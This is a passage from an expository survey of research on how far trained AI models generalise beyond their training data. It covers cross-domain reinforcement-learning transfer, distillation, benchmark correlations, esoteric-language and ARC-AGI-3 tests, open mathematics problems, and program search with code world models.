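In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found much less transfer. They compared 18 models trained by reinforcement learning with the models they were trained from, using 16 benchmarks. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.87 points in the domains the models were trained on and fell by 3.19 points elsewhere. In a controlled experiment, they trained three copies of a small model on 40,000 problems each, one on mathematics, one on programming, and one on less structured subjects such as law and medicine. Training on either mathematics or programming improved performance on the other, but not on law, finance or medicine. Training on the less structured subjects also improved performance on mathematics and programming.

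The choice of starting model may explain part of the disagreement. Hu and colleagues chose models that could already follow basic instructions, while Huan and colleagues started with one that had only been pre-trained. A model that has only been pre-trained has more to gain from any practice at answering questions.

### Skill or a way of answering

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, also started from a model that had only been pre-trained, Qwen3-4B-Base. They trained each copy of it on 5,000 problems from either mathematics, science, logic or puzzles. The logic problems were about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The table shows how many percentage points each copy gained during training.

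| Trained on | Mathematics test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

Knights and knaves improved the model's mathematics almost as much as mathematics did. Nothing like that happened in the other direction.

The science column shows why we should be careful about calling such gains transfer. The test, GPQA, offers four options for each question, so guessing would score 25%. The model began at about 10%, presumably because it often failed to give an answer in a form that the marking program could read. Training on mathematics raised its score to 19.6% and training on logic to 21.5%. Both scores are still worse than guessing, so the model could have made these gains without getting better at science.

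*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) tries to separate transferred skill from better presentation of answers. The researchers trained a model to find counterexamples, then tested it on ordinary mathematics problems. On one test, its score rose from 13% to 65%. On GSM8K, a test of easier problems, reinforcement learning raised the score only from 83% to 88%, and fine-tuning on examples alone gave no improvement. The smaller gain is better evidence of transferred skill, because the model was already presenting its GSM8K answers properly before the training.

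Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, found a pattern similar to the one Yang and colleagues found, but in larger models. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from each of six domains. Mathematics, programming and science improved with training in other domains, while logic, predicting what a program will do, and reading tables improved much only with training in the same domain. Each run continued until its scores levelled off, so the models should have had time to learn how to answer.

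Both teams explain their results by suggesting that pre-training had covered mathematics and science well but logic puzzles poorly. Practice at something else could therefore bring out more existing skill in mathematics and science than in logic puzzles. If that is right, the apparent transfer from knights and knaves to mathematics depends on earlier coverage of mathematics, and the practice would work a little like the hint that Gick and Holyoak gave their students. Testing this directly would require pre-training a model again without the mathematics, which none of these researchers did.

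More varied practice seems to help within a broad area. *EnvFactory* (2026) reports training models to use software tools in 50, 75 or 85 simulated environments. Their scores on unfamiliar tool-use tasks rose with each increase, though the last ten environments added less than the 25 before. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026), training on 20,000 artificial programming problems of four kinds improved a model's mathematics more than training on 25,000 real contest problems did. Sutskever's worry about environments modelled on the tests would apply less to this kind of training, because it helped outside its own subject.

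The order of training can matter as much as the choice of tasks. When Yang and colleagues trained one model on mathematics and then science, it scored 83% on mathematics and 41% on science. The reverse order gave 78% and 25%, which was worse at science than the 38% scored by a model trained only on science. A model trained on a mix of mathematics, science and logic scored 80%, 40% and 95%, compared with 83%, 38% and 88% for three separately trained models. A single model could therefore roughly match three specialists, and beat the specialist at logic, but training on one subject after another could undo much of the benefit.

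### Merging specialists

Another approach is to train specialists separately and then teach a single network to do what they all do. In on-policy distillation, the student network writes its own answers, and at every word a teacher network shows what probabilities it would have given to the possible next words. Training reduces

Σ_t D( π_student(· | h_t) ‖ π_teacher(· | h_t) ),

where h_t is the problem and the answer so far, and D measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. With several teachers, each one supervises the problems in its own field. This is an engineer's version of a producer of specialists, except that the result is one trained model.

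Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, tested how much the student acquires. The student was Qwen3-8B, and its teachers in the first experiments were copies of it that had each specialised in one set of mathematics problems through reinforcement learning. On two easier tests, the students reached 97% of their teachers' scores. On three harder tests, the students scored 8.6 points lower than the model had before this training, and the teachers scored 11.4 points lower. Students with several teachers lost 11.2 points, while networks trained by reinforcement learning on the same mixtures lost 15.7.

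These losses partly result from how the researchers sorted the tests. They counted a test as in-distribution only if all three teachers kept at least 97% of the original score on it, so every test they called out-of-distribution was one where some teacher had got worse. But the sorting doesn't explain all of the losses. When the teacher was the much larger Qwen3-32B, the student matched it almost perfectly on the easier tests but still lost 3 points on the harder ones, even though this teacher was generally better than the student had been.

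The researchers then taught students two skills at once and tested them on tasks that need both.

| Task that needs both skills | Before training | After training on both skills |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing real software (programming and using tools) | 6.6 | 8.1 |
| Calculating from long financial documents | 55.4 | 60.6 |
| Solving long, padded arithmetic problems | 50.9 | 49.8 |
| Answering questions about long programs | 44.0 | 44.0 |

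The students stayed below the best teacher on all four. That comparison is a little unfair to the students, because these teachers were stronger models from outside. The lack of improvement in the last two rows is more informative. In the arithmetic case, the student had improved from 40.5 to 56.2 on long documents and from 83.4 to 95.5 on GSM8K, yet it did slightly worse when it needed both skills together.

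Composition did succeed in a simpler setting. Wang and colleagues trained a tiny transformer on two arithmetic operations separately and held out both ways of combining them. Distilled students correctly solved about 80–90% of the problems that combined the operations, and a network trained by reinforcement learning on both operations eventually did better.

Broader data removed the losses on harder mathematics. When 10% of the problems came from a more varied collection, the student of Qwen3-32B beat its original scores on all five tests. These problems may have helped it generalise, or may simply have covered more of what the harder tests contain. The researchers trained each Qwen3 student with only one random seed, and their main experiments used only one size of student.

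### One number for every skill

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, which might suggest that training produces a general ability. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, compared the rankings of models on 17 benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73. The correlation was nearly as high between benchmarks from different categories (0.68) as between benchmarks from the same category (0.79). Epoch's Capabilities Index, now built from 41 benchmarks, puts every model on a single scale.

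Several researchers have used factor analysis or a related method to estimate how much of the variation between models a single underlying dimension explains. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models and ten benchmarks, and *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports 79% for recent leading models. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90%, but for only 19 models and five benchmarks. It also reports a correlation of just 0.04 between a programming test and a test of hard general knowledge.

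We can get figures like these without any transfer. Suppose a model's score on each benchmark is *b* + *e*, where *b* depends on how much its developer spent on training data for every subject, and *e* is particular to the model and the benchmark. If *b* has a variance of 4 and *e* a variance of 1, the correlation between any two benchmarks is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. For *k* benchmarks that all correlate at ρ, the largest single dimension accounts for

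(1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k

of the variation, which is 82% for ten benchmarks. Yet in this invented world, training a model on law does nothing for its programming. Rich developers just buy more data about both.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* draws a similar contrast between one deep ability that governs performance at everything and many unrelated abilities that developers work on at once because customers want them all. Either would produce much the same scores. In Epoch's data, one dimension accounted for about half the variation. A much weaker second dimension separated models that were good at acting on a computer but poor at vision and advanced mathematics, all of them versions of Anthropic's Claude, from the rest. Because Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents, Epoch AI took this as slight evidence that developers have to work on abilities separately.

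The range of models in the data also affects how strongly scores on different tasks correlate. Epoch AI notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which pushes correlations up. Size has a similar effect. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), the largest of three factors in one earlier study correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind Epoch's index, acknowledges that a single number can't fully describe what a model can do. The index can still predict scores well, because prediction doesn't require knowing why they rise together.

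A correlation between two skills can't show whether one produces the other, as with chess players' high scores on cognitive tests. Researchers have to train the first skill and measure the second, as in the experiments with reinforcement learning. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, training on logic raised the model's logic scores by 77 points, while training on mathematics raised them by 9. If a single deep ability governed everything, the gain from mathematics should have been much larger. That is evidence against a single ability in a model with 4 billion parameters at one late stage of training. It is weaker evidence about pre-training, which covers far more subjects and might build abilities that all of them use.

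Epoch AI suggests testing models on something very unusual to see whether the scores still follow the general dimension. But outsiders don't know what the models trained on, so they can't tell what would be unusual. If the abilities turn out to be mostly separate, developers could still keep raising every score, but they would have to work on each ability separately.

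## How far trained systems go beyond their training data

The companies that build the leading models don't disclose their training data, so outsiders can't be certain that a test of these models is out-of-distribution. A puzzle that looks new to us may resemble thousands of pages that a model trained on.

Popular tests overlap with training data. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Voigt, Habeck and Giesen, 2026) mentions earlier findings of severe overlap for HumanEval and MBPP, two standard programming tests. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) cites a study of GSM8K, the test of easier mathematics problems, in which some models were up to 8% less accurate on a similar set without such overlap. Testing models only on problems published after their training ended stops them from copying the answers. But a new problem can be nearly the same as an old one, and nobody can measure how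 similar they are without the training data.

Researchers can get round this by training small networks on data they control, which gives clear answers, but about systems that are not used in practice. They can also test the large models people do use on material that was probably rare in training, though the answers are less certain.

### New frequencies and new cases

Voigt and colleagues chose to control the data. They distinguish two ways in which a test can differ from training, using the support of a distribution, which is the set of cases with a probability above zero:

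- density generalisation means doing well when training and test have the same support but the cases turn up with different frequencies
- support generalisation means doing well when the test contains only cases outside the support of the training distribution

Suppose 90% of our tug-of-war records are of one-a-side matches and 10% are of three-a-side matches. Reversing these proportions in the test would test density generalisation, while testing only on five-a-side matches would test support generalisation.

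The programs in their experiment were formulas in one variable, such as sin(x) + x, with up to six operations. The researchers listed every valid formula, about 7 million in all. A network received 1,000 pairs of inputs and outputs and had to write a formula that fit them all. The researchers trained small transformers on a million formulas at a time and tested them on 1,000 others.

Because they had the complete list, they could measure how far apart any two programs were, in two ways. For behaviour, they compared the shapes of the programs' graphs. They ran each program on a fixed set of inputs and converted every output *y* to

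z = (y − μ) / σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that program's outputs. This removes differences of scale, so x and x + x count as behaving alike. For structure, they compared how the operations nest inside one another. For positive numbers, log(x · x) and log(x) + log(x) behave identically but have different structures.

They then built three training sets: one spread evenly over behaviours, one spread evenly over structures, and a diverse one meant to cover both. The table gives the percentage of programs each network got right at the first attempt.

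| Training set | Diverse test | Test spread over behaviours | Test spread over structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse | 19.3 | 18.9 | 19.5 |
| Spread over behaviours | 9.9 | 30.5 | 10.6 |
| Spread over structures | 15.5 | 13.2 | 18.4 |

Voigt and colleagues summarise this as a rise from about 10% to about 19% in out-of-distribution performance. The last column gives the fairest comparison (10.6% against 19.5%), because neither network had trained on that distribution. The improvement over the network trained on varied structures was smaller, from 13.2% to 18.9% on the behaviour test. Diverse training made performance steadier across tests, but the network trained on varied behaviours still did much better than the others on its own kind of test.

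To test support generalisation, the networks were trained only on programs inside a boundary that enclosed the 80% nearest the centre of the range. When the boundary separated familiar from unfamiliar behaviour, accuracy was 13.1% on both sides. When it separated familiar from unfamiliar structure, accuracy fell from 18.8% inside to 13.0% outside, a drop of about six percentage points, or about 30% in relative terms. So the networks could use familiar structures to produce behaviour that was not in their training data, but they were worse at writing unfamiliar structures.

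The programs outside the boundary might also be harder for any network, whatever it trained on. Training another network on those programs and giving it the same test would show how much of the six-point gap comes from unfamiliarity. Larger networks did better on both sides of the boundary, but the gap didn't close, and each further gain of the same size required several times as much computing power as the last.

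Giving the network more attempts helped a great deal. With ten, the diverse network found a correct formula for 47% of the programs in the diverse test. A system could use this in practice, since it can run each formula on the 1,000 pairs and keep one that fits. But if every program had had the same 19.3% chance on each independent attempt, ten attempts would have solved

1 − 0.807¹⁰ ≈ 88%.

The shortfall means the network kept failing on many of the same programs. Repeating the attempt is a weak form of search, and it still left a gap between familiar (42%) and unfamiliar (31%) structures.

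When tested outside their training distribution, the networks tended to solve the programs that were closer to something in the training data. Voigt and colleagues suspect that large models score very highly on programming benchmarks for the same reason, since training on most of the internet leaves few problems far from a known one. That is plausible, but their networks had at most eight layers and wrote each formula without intermediate steps. Writing out steps can greatly extend what a network does with the same training, as we saw with chains of operations.

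### Orbits without gravity

A network can also predict new cases well and still lack the model that would make it useful for anything else. In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus. This predicts a planet's position very accurately but doesn't explain it. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of force,

F = G · m₁m₂ / r²,

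where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The same law also covers problems that have nothing to do with ellipses.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a transformer makes the same move from Kepler's description of orbits to Newton's law of force. They simulated planets orbiting suns under Newton's law, recorded the positions at regular intervals and trained the network to predict the next ones. Its predictions were accurate even for solar systems that weren't in the training data. They then fine-tuned it on a small set of examples to give the force on a planet at each point of its orbit. If the network had been using Newton's law to predict the positions, a few examples should have been enough.

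The network predicted the forces poorly. The researchers ran its predictions through a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, and the law it found made no physical sense. When they used different solar systems, they got a different law. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up, describes the same failure in a GPT-2-sized transformer trained on up to 20 billion tokens, and says the reason for it remained unclear.

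Part of the explanation may be that predicting orbits doesn't require knowing the force. A planet's own mass almost cancels out of its path, so training did little to make the network represent that mass, even though the force depends on it. Fine-tuning can also damage good features, as Kumar and colleagues showed. Neither point explains why the network's law changed from one set of solar systems to another.

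Vafa and colleagues developed a more general test, which they call an inductive bias probe. Imagine a counter on a row of squares. The network reads a list of moves, such as "left, right, right", and what matters is the square where the counter ends up. We now invent many small tasks. In each one, every square has a random label of 0 or 1, and we adapt the network to the task with a few labelled lists of moves. We then compare its answers for pairs of other lists:

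R = probability of the same answer when two lists end on the same square

D = probability of different answers when they end on different squares

A network that keeps track of the square scores close to 1 on R and about 1/2 on D, because two random labels differ half the time. A network that always answers 0 also scores 1 on R, but 0 on D. A network that looks only at the last move often gives different answers for "left, right" and "right, left", which end on the same square, so its R is low.

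The researchers ran this kind of probe on networks trained on similar puzzles and on the board game Othello. The networks tended to group positions by which moves were legal next. In our row of squares, that would mean treating all the middle squares alike, since the counter can move either way from each. Training a network to predict legal moves naturally leads to this grouping, because the network can predict them without telling those squares apart. Networks that scored better on the probe also did better when fine-tuned for new tasks that depended on the true position.

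This experiment gives the clearest example so far of a trained model that predicts well without having learned the right model of the world. It counts against the idea that good prediction is enough to produce a general model of the world. But requiring the right model is a demanding standard. Most people can judge where a thrown ball will land, yet hardly any of them could have worked out a law of force from watching balls, and no one had the law of gravity until Newton. Whether people do better than trained models from the same kind of experience is a separate question.

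### Signs of novelty inside a network

If we can't see a model's training data, its internal activity might still reveal when an input is unfamiliar. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, tried this with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the first network's activity x as a long list of features z, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild x from the list. The researchers expected an unfamiliar input to activate rarer features, to leave a larger error in the rebuilt version x̂, or both. They combined the two signs in one score,

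‖x − x̂‖² / s + Σ z_i · log((1 − p_i) / p_i),

where s is the typical rebuilding error and p_i is how often feature i is active on the data used to train the autoencoder. A feature active 1% of the time adds 4.6 times its strength to the score, while one active half the time adds nothing.

They first tested this on a small network they had trained on children's stories without spelling mistakes, so any typo would be new to it. Text with a typo in every word activated nearly 30% more features than the clean text.

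They then added typos to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. With typos in only 5% of the words, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 66.7% to 51.0%, and that of GPT-5-thinking-nano, a small reasoning model, from 91.3% to 86.5%. These are large losses for something a human reader would barely notice. But web text is full of typos, so the models were probably seeing more typos than usual rather than a new kind of case. The losses may also not come entirely from words becoming harder to recognise, because GPT-4o mini lost 7 points with typos in 5% of the words and only about 6 more when the rate rose to 75%.

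The method can get round undisclosed training data only when the network's activity is accessible. Suresh and colleagues could compute the score for Llama but not for OpenAI's models, whose training data are among those outsiders most want to know about.

### Programming in Brainfuck

For closed models, researchers need indirect evidence that a task was rare in training. Sharma and Chopra used esoteric programming languages, which people invent for fun and hardly anyone uses. In May 2026, the code-sharing site GitHub had 684,596 collections of code tagged as Python, 2,028 tagged as Brainfuck, and 11 tagged as Shakespeare, a language in which programs are written as plays. Esoteric languages have almost no commercial value, so developers have little reason to train models on them deliberately.

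EsoLang-Bench, first published in March 2026, consists of 80 short problems, such as adding two numbers or sorting a list. The best models solved all of them in Python or JavaScript. Sharma and Chopra had five models solve the same problems in Brainfuck, Befunge-98, Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, with the language's documentation in the prompt. A solution had to pass all six tests. The highest score for any model in any of these languages was 11.2%, and no model solved a problem above the easiest of the four difficulty levels.

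Brainfuck shows why this is difficult. It has eight commands, each a single character, which act on a row of memory cells. The program

`[->+<]`

repeats the commands in the brackets until the current cell is zero. Each time, it subtracts one, moves right, adds one and moves back. If the two cells start with 2 and 3, they become 1 and 4, then 0 and 5, so the program has added them. To add numbers that a user types, it must also convert the digits into a number, deal with minus signs and turn the result back into digits, all without named variables.

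Adding three solved examples to the prompt raised scores by only 0.8 points on average. Five rounds of feedback from an interpreter, the program that runs the code, helped a little more and produced the 11.2%. An earlier version of *EsoLang-Bench* concluded in its abstract that in-context learning mainly activates what a model acquired in training and doesn't enable genuine learning.

However, the scores may be low simply because unfamiliar languages are hard. Sharma and Chopra reply that AI systems have reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, so difficulty alone can't explain scores this low. But a system that is good at geometry may still lose track of which memory cell a program is using. Their figures also fit poorly with rarity as the main cause. Befunge-98 had fewer GitHub repositories than Whitespace (86 against 125), yet models did best on Befunge-98 and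 solved no problems in Whitespace. Sharma and Chopra accept that they can't prove the cause without controlling the training. That would mean inventing a small language and varying how much of it otherwise identical networks see.

### The same model with tools

Three months later, the same group reported different results in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026). This time, models had a workspace in which they could edit files, run code as often as they liked and keep useful pieces from one problem to the next. The researchers left out Unlambda because its interpreter was too slow. Each model had three chances to submit a solution and learned only how many of the six hidden tests it had passed.

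GPT-5.4 had never solved a problem in Whitespace. With the workspace it solved all 80, and it averaged 99.7% over the four languages. The change was similar in Brainfuck:

| What GPT-5.4 could do | Brainfuck problems solved, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Give one answer, with the documentation | 2 |
| Revise its answer up to five times after feedback | 5 |
| Use the workspace, but only write Brainfuck directly | 29 |
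| Use the workspace freely | 79 |

The step from 29 to 79 came from a strategy that wasn't in the instructions, called metaprogramming. The strongest models mostly stopped writing Brainfuck directly and instead wrote Python programs that generated it. For the problem of adding two numbers, Claude Opus 4.6 first wrote 1,884 characters of Brainfuck by hand and failed. It then wrote a Python generator that produced a program 13 times as long, which passed every test. In Python it could name each memory cell and reuse a correct piece of arithmetic, instead of keeping count of positions by hand.

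This is close to what Roitblat means by changing the formulation. The model replaced a problem about single-character commands with one about named quantities, without changing its parameters. The earlier conclusion about in-context learning was therefore too strong, or at least applied only to models without tools. The EsoLang-Bench website had already reported that agents with interpreters scored about twice as well as models that only answered prompts, but the best score it gave for Brainfuck was 13.8%.

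Kimi K2.5 averaged only 11.3% over the four languages, and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 24.7%. Yet all six models in the study had scored within seven points of one another on SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real repairs to Python software. Models with similar scores on familiar work can therefore differ widely on unfamiliar work.

The researchers also tried to pass the strategy on to three weaker models. The table shows the number of Brainfuck problems solved out of 80.

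| Model | No help | Written advice | Advice and a library of helper code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 |

Gick and Holyoak's students mostly needed a hint and could work out the rest themselves. Here, a hint in words made almost no difference. The two middling models could assemble solutions to problems that the library didn't contain, but only once they had the working parts. Haiku couldn't do this even with the parts. Finding the right idea and building it are separate abilities, and a single test score mixes them.

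Sharma and colleagues don't claim that the tasks were formally out-of-distribution, because they can't see the training data. The models could already sort a list, and programmers have for decades written programs that generate other programs, but the combination was unusual. In the terms of Voigt and colleagues, the models seem to have used familiar parts to produce a result in an unfamiliar place, and the interpreter showed which attempts worked.

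### Games without instructions

The esoteric languages come with documentation and clearly stated problems. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs Chollet's competition, consists of small games that the player has never seen, with no explanation of the rules or the goal. The player has to work these out by making moves and watching what happens. People can solve all of the games.

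When the foundation released the test in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score of the leading AI models, at 0.50%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. It scored 99.9% with another harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what stays in the model's input.

A rise like that in six months shows that these systems are not simply incapable of handling new games, but there are several possible explanations for the improvement.

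Developers may have trained their models on similar games. That wouldn't be cheating, and the models could still have learned a real skill. In the experiment by Raventós and colleagues, a network trained on enough different machines could deal with new ones from the same family. But such training changes what the test measures. A new game that would otherwise lie outside the support of the training distribution may fall inside it once a developer has trained the model on thousands of similar invented games. A high score would then show that the developer anticipated the test well. OpenAI could tell how much this mattered by training the same model without any such games, but outsiders can't.

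How the system works during the test also affects its score. The two scores for GPT-6 Astra differ by 37 points, though they came from the same model in the same month. Someone who plays an unfamiliar game remembers which moves failed and stops repeating them. A model can do this only if its input still contains a usable record of those moves, and the harness determines whether it does. Keeping notes is a reasonable part of learning a game, so it would be odd to dismiss the higher score altogether. But that score measures the model together with OpenAI's software, which people designed.

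Some of the improvement may also be generalisation of the kind Sutskever thinks current models lack, where practice at programming and mathematics makes a model better at exploring something different. The published scores can't separate this from the effect of practice on games. The best evidence would come from testing models on another family of games, built on different principles and kept secret until the test. If models that had mastered ARC-AGI-3 started near zero again on the new games, practice on games would be the better explanation for the improvement.

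Opus 4.6's results suggest that there are different kinds of novelty. The model scored 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3 but solved 86.9% of the problems in esoteric programming languages. Both tests used unfamiliar material, but only ARC-AGI-3 required the model to work out its goal.

### Problems without a known answer

Unsolved mathematical problems avoid part of the difficulty with training data, because no model can have memorised a solution that nobody has found. They also test Roitblat's prediction about insight problems.

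The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of problems, and a public database records which are still open. Sharma and Chopra cite a study by Feng and colleagues (2026) that ran an agent based on Google's Gemini on 700 of the problems listed as open. The agent found solutions to 13. Eight of these had already been published but were missing from the database, and the other five seemed to be new. Epoch AI later gave GPT-6 Astra 68 open Erdős problems, with a fixed budget for each run, and it solved two.

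These fractions are small, but the problems are listed as unsolved, and a human expert with a similar budget would probably solve few or none of them. The eight rediscoveries are a warning that a problem listed as open may have an answer in the training data.

Other discoveries came from explicit search. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, has a language model propose changes to a program, runs the results, and keeps the best ones as starting points for more changes. It found a way to multiply two 4×4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, compared with 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 for the ordinary method. The previous best in this setting was 49, which nobody had improved on for 56 years. It came from Volker Strassen's 1969 method for multiplying 2×2 grids with seven multiplications instead of eight, applied first to blocks of the larger grids and then within those blocks (7 × 7 = 49).

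AlphaEvolve is poor evidence that a trained network generalises by itself, because it discards most of what the model proposes. But search alone wouldn't have been enough either, since there are far too many possible programs to try at random. The model's proposals have to be much better than chance. People supplied the measure of success, the number of multiplications, which made it possible to tell a slightly better program from a slightly worse one. The number of empty squares on the mutilated chessboard didn't help to compare attempts in this way.

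So the simplest form of Roitblat's prediction, that models can't solve problems whose answers nobody has published, looks wrong. A narrower form may still be right. A problem can be unsolved because it needs a new way of looking at it, or because no one has had the time to try all the standard methods on it. Counting solved problems doesn't show which kind they were. To find out whether a model came up with anything like the colouring argument, mathematicians have to read the proofs and judge where the main idea came from.

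### What an odd error can tell us

Some trained systems can write correct code in the programming language Brainfuck but lose marks over a few misspelt words. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue against treating such mistakes as revealing what a system is really like while explaining away its successes. They define general intelligence as the ability to achieve a broad range of goals in a broad range of environments. A system can have a great deal of this ability and still fail at things that people find obvious, because every intelligent system has blind spots that depend on how it is built. We consider humans generally intelligent even though they can't calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads.

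The argument that a misread word can't disprove general intelligence also limits what we can infer from success. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that language models already score above the human average on IQ tests, and that this doesn't show they can cope with a wide range of real situations. People who do well on such puzzles may also have other abilities, but a machine that does well need not have them, so a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 can't establish general intelligence.

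They also doubt that any single number could sum up such a mixture, since someone has to decide how much each task counts and nothing about the model determines the right weights. Opus 4.6 averages 44% across ARC-AGI-3 and the esoteric languages if the two count equally, but 9% if the ARC-AGI-3 games count nine times as much as the languages.

By this argument, we shouldn't judge a system on isolated mistakes, but its failures can still be informative. People who collect odd errors usually go looking for them, so we can learn little from their collections about how often a system fails. We can learn more from a test whose cases are drawn from a whole range without looking at the answers first. Voigt and colleagues used such a test to find that their networks were worse at unfamiliar structures. The orbit result also shows a pattern of failure, because the network's law of force was wrong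 for one set of solar systems after another. If breadth is what makes intelligence general, a pattern of failure across many environments is direct evidence about how general a system is, whether or not the individual errors look strange.

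## Whether adding explicit model-building makes systems more general

If trained networks cope badly with some new problems because they can't build and combine models, a system that makes a network do this explicitly should solve problems the network can't solve alone. Wong and colleagues' system matched people's judgments better than Llama did alone, but this doesn't show that it can solve more problems. A fair test needs the same network and about the same computing power with and without explicit model-building, and most published comparisons change at least one of them.

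### Chollet's case for assembling programs

In *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet describes a trained network as a database that interpolates, answering new questions by blending what it stored in training. He gives the example of a transformer trained on hundreds of thousands of sums such as 4357 + 8936, which gets most new sums right but keeps making occasional mistakes. He attributes these mistakes to the network's use of a chain of smooth transformations, which suit recognising images but not applying rules with separate steps, such as carrying a digit.

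Chollet argues that people can deal with novelty because nothing is entirely new. He compares experience to a kaleidoscope, where a few glass beads produce endless patterns. He thinks networks are decent at extracting the reusable pieces, though they need far too much data to do it, but he denies that a network with frozen parameters can recombine them. He believes such a network would need thousands of trial launches to land a rocket on the moon, while people can work out the physics and succeed within a few.

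Chollet's main evidence is ARC-AGI, his set of puzzles about coloured grids. Between 2019 and 2025, developers scaled up language models about 50,000-fold, but scores on the original puzzles rose only from 0% to about 10%. In December 2024, OpenAI previewed o3, which reasons at length before it answers. It scored 76% at about $200 per puzzle and 88% at over $20,000. Chollet attributes the improvement to the search and adaptation that such systems do during the test. But OpenAI had also trained o3 differently from earlier models, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from searching.

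In the addition example, a network that can't add reliably can still write the line `a + b` and have a computer run it. Its parameters then need to hold the skill of writing the program, but not the program itself.

### Searching for a program

An ARC puzzle shows a few input grids with their outputs, and the solver has to apply the same rule to a new input. Here is a miniature version with rows of numbers instead of grids:

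- (3, 1, 2) becomes (2, 1, 3)
- (5, 4, 4) becomes (4, 4, 5)

A computer could look for the rule by trying every program built from a list of basic operations. With 50 operations and programs of five steps, there are 50⁵ programs, or about 312 million. Suppose a network can narrow each step to the five likeliest operations. That leaves 5⁵, or 3,125. The network's first guess can be wrong, as long as the right program is somewhere among its suggestions. The search then goes like this:

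1. Propose. The network reads the examples and writes a program, such as "sort the numbers from smallest to largest".
2. Run. A computer applies the program to the example inputs and gets (1, 2, 3) and (4, 4, 5).
3. Check. The second output is right, but the first should have been (2, 1, 3).
4. Revise. The network sees the mismatch and writes "reverse the row", which gets both examples right.

However, "swap the two end numbers" gets both right as well. On the new input (1, 2, 3, 4), reversing gives (4, 3, 2, 1) and swapping gives (4, 2, 3, 1). Checking rules out programs that fail an example, but it gives us no way to choose between programs that fit every example, just as our tug-of-war records gave us no way to choose between total weight and average weight.

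Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, call loops of this kind the defining theme of that year's competition. The top entry scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of grid puzzles. What gets revised may not have to be a program. According to ARC Prize, a system called SOAR, which searches for programs and fine-tunes its language model on records of its own searches, reached up to 52% on the original puzzles. The Tiny Recursive Model, a single network with about 7 million parameters that repeatedly revises its own answer, reached about 45%. The two systems were trained differently, so we can't conclude much from the seven-point gap, but a small network evidently solved many of the puzzles by revising answers instead of code.

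### Playing from a written model

A program can also describe how an environment works, and a planner can use this "code world model" to try out actions before taking them. *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024) had language models write such programs in Python and improve them through repeated tests. *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to board and card games and compared it with having the same language model choose moves directly.

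Gemini 2.5 Pro received the rules of a game in English and the records of five games of random play. It then wrote functions that list the legal moves, carry out a move and determine who has won. The researchers' software turned the recorded moves into tests and sent failures back to Gemini until the program passed them all or the budget ran out. Monte Carlo tree search, a standard planning method, chose each move by running 1,000 simulations in the resulting program, looking further ahead along the more promising lines of play. The opponent was Gemini 2.5 Pro with the same rules and records, but it picked its own moves after reasoning about them.

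The planner with the written model beat or matched Gemini in nine of ten games, four of which the researchers had invented for the study. The table shows its results in the five games without hidden information, over 200 matches each.

| Game | Won | Drawn | Lost | Wins because Gemini failed to make a legal move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backgammon | 200 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Generalised chess (invented) | 200 | 0 | 0 | 189 |
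| Connect four | 200 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Generalised tic-tac-toe (invented) | 182 | 1 | 17 | 0 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 5 | 195 | 0 | 0 |

The backgammon result doesn't measure strategy, because Gemini forfeited every match. Gemini had to work out which moves were legal, while the program listed them. In gin rummy, the written model predicted only about three quarters of the test moves correctly, but the player using it still beat Gemini easily because Gemini forfeited at least 99% of the matches. Against a planner that used the real rules, the player with the written model forfeited 94% of the matches.

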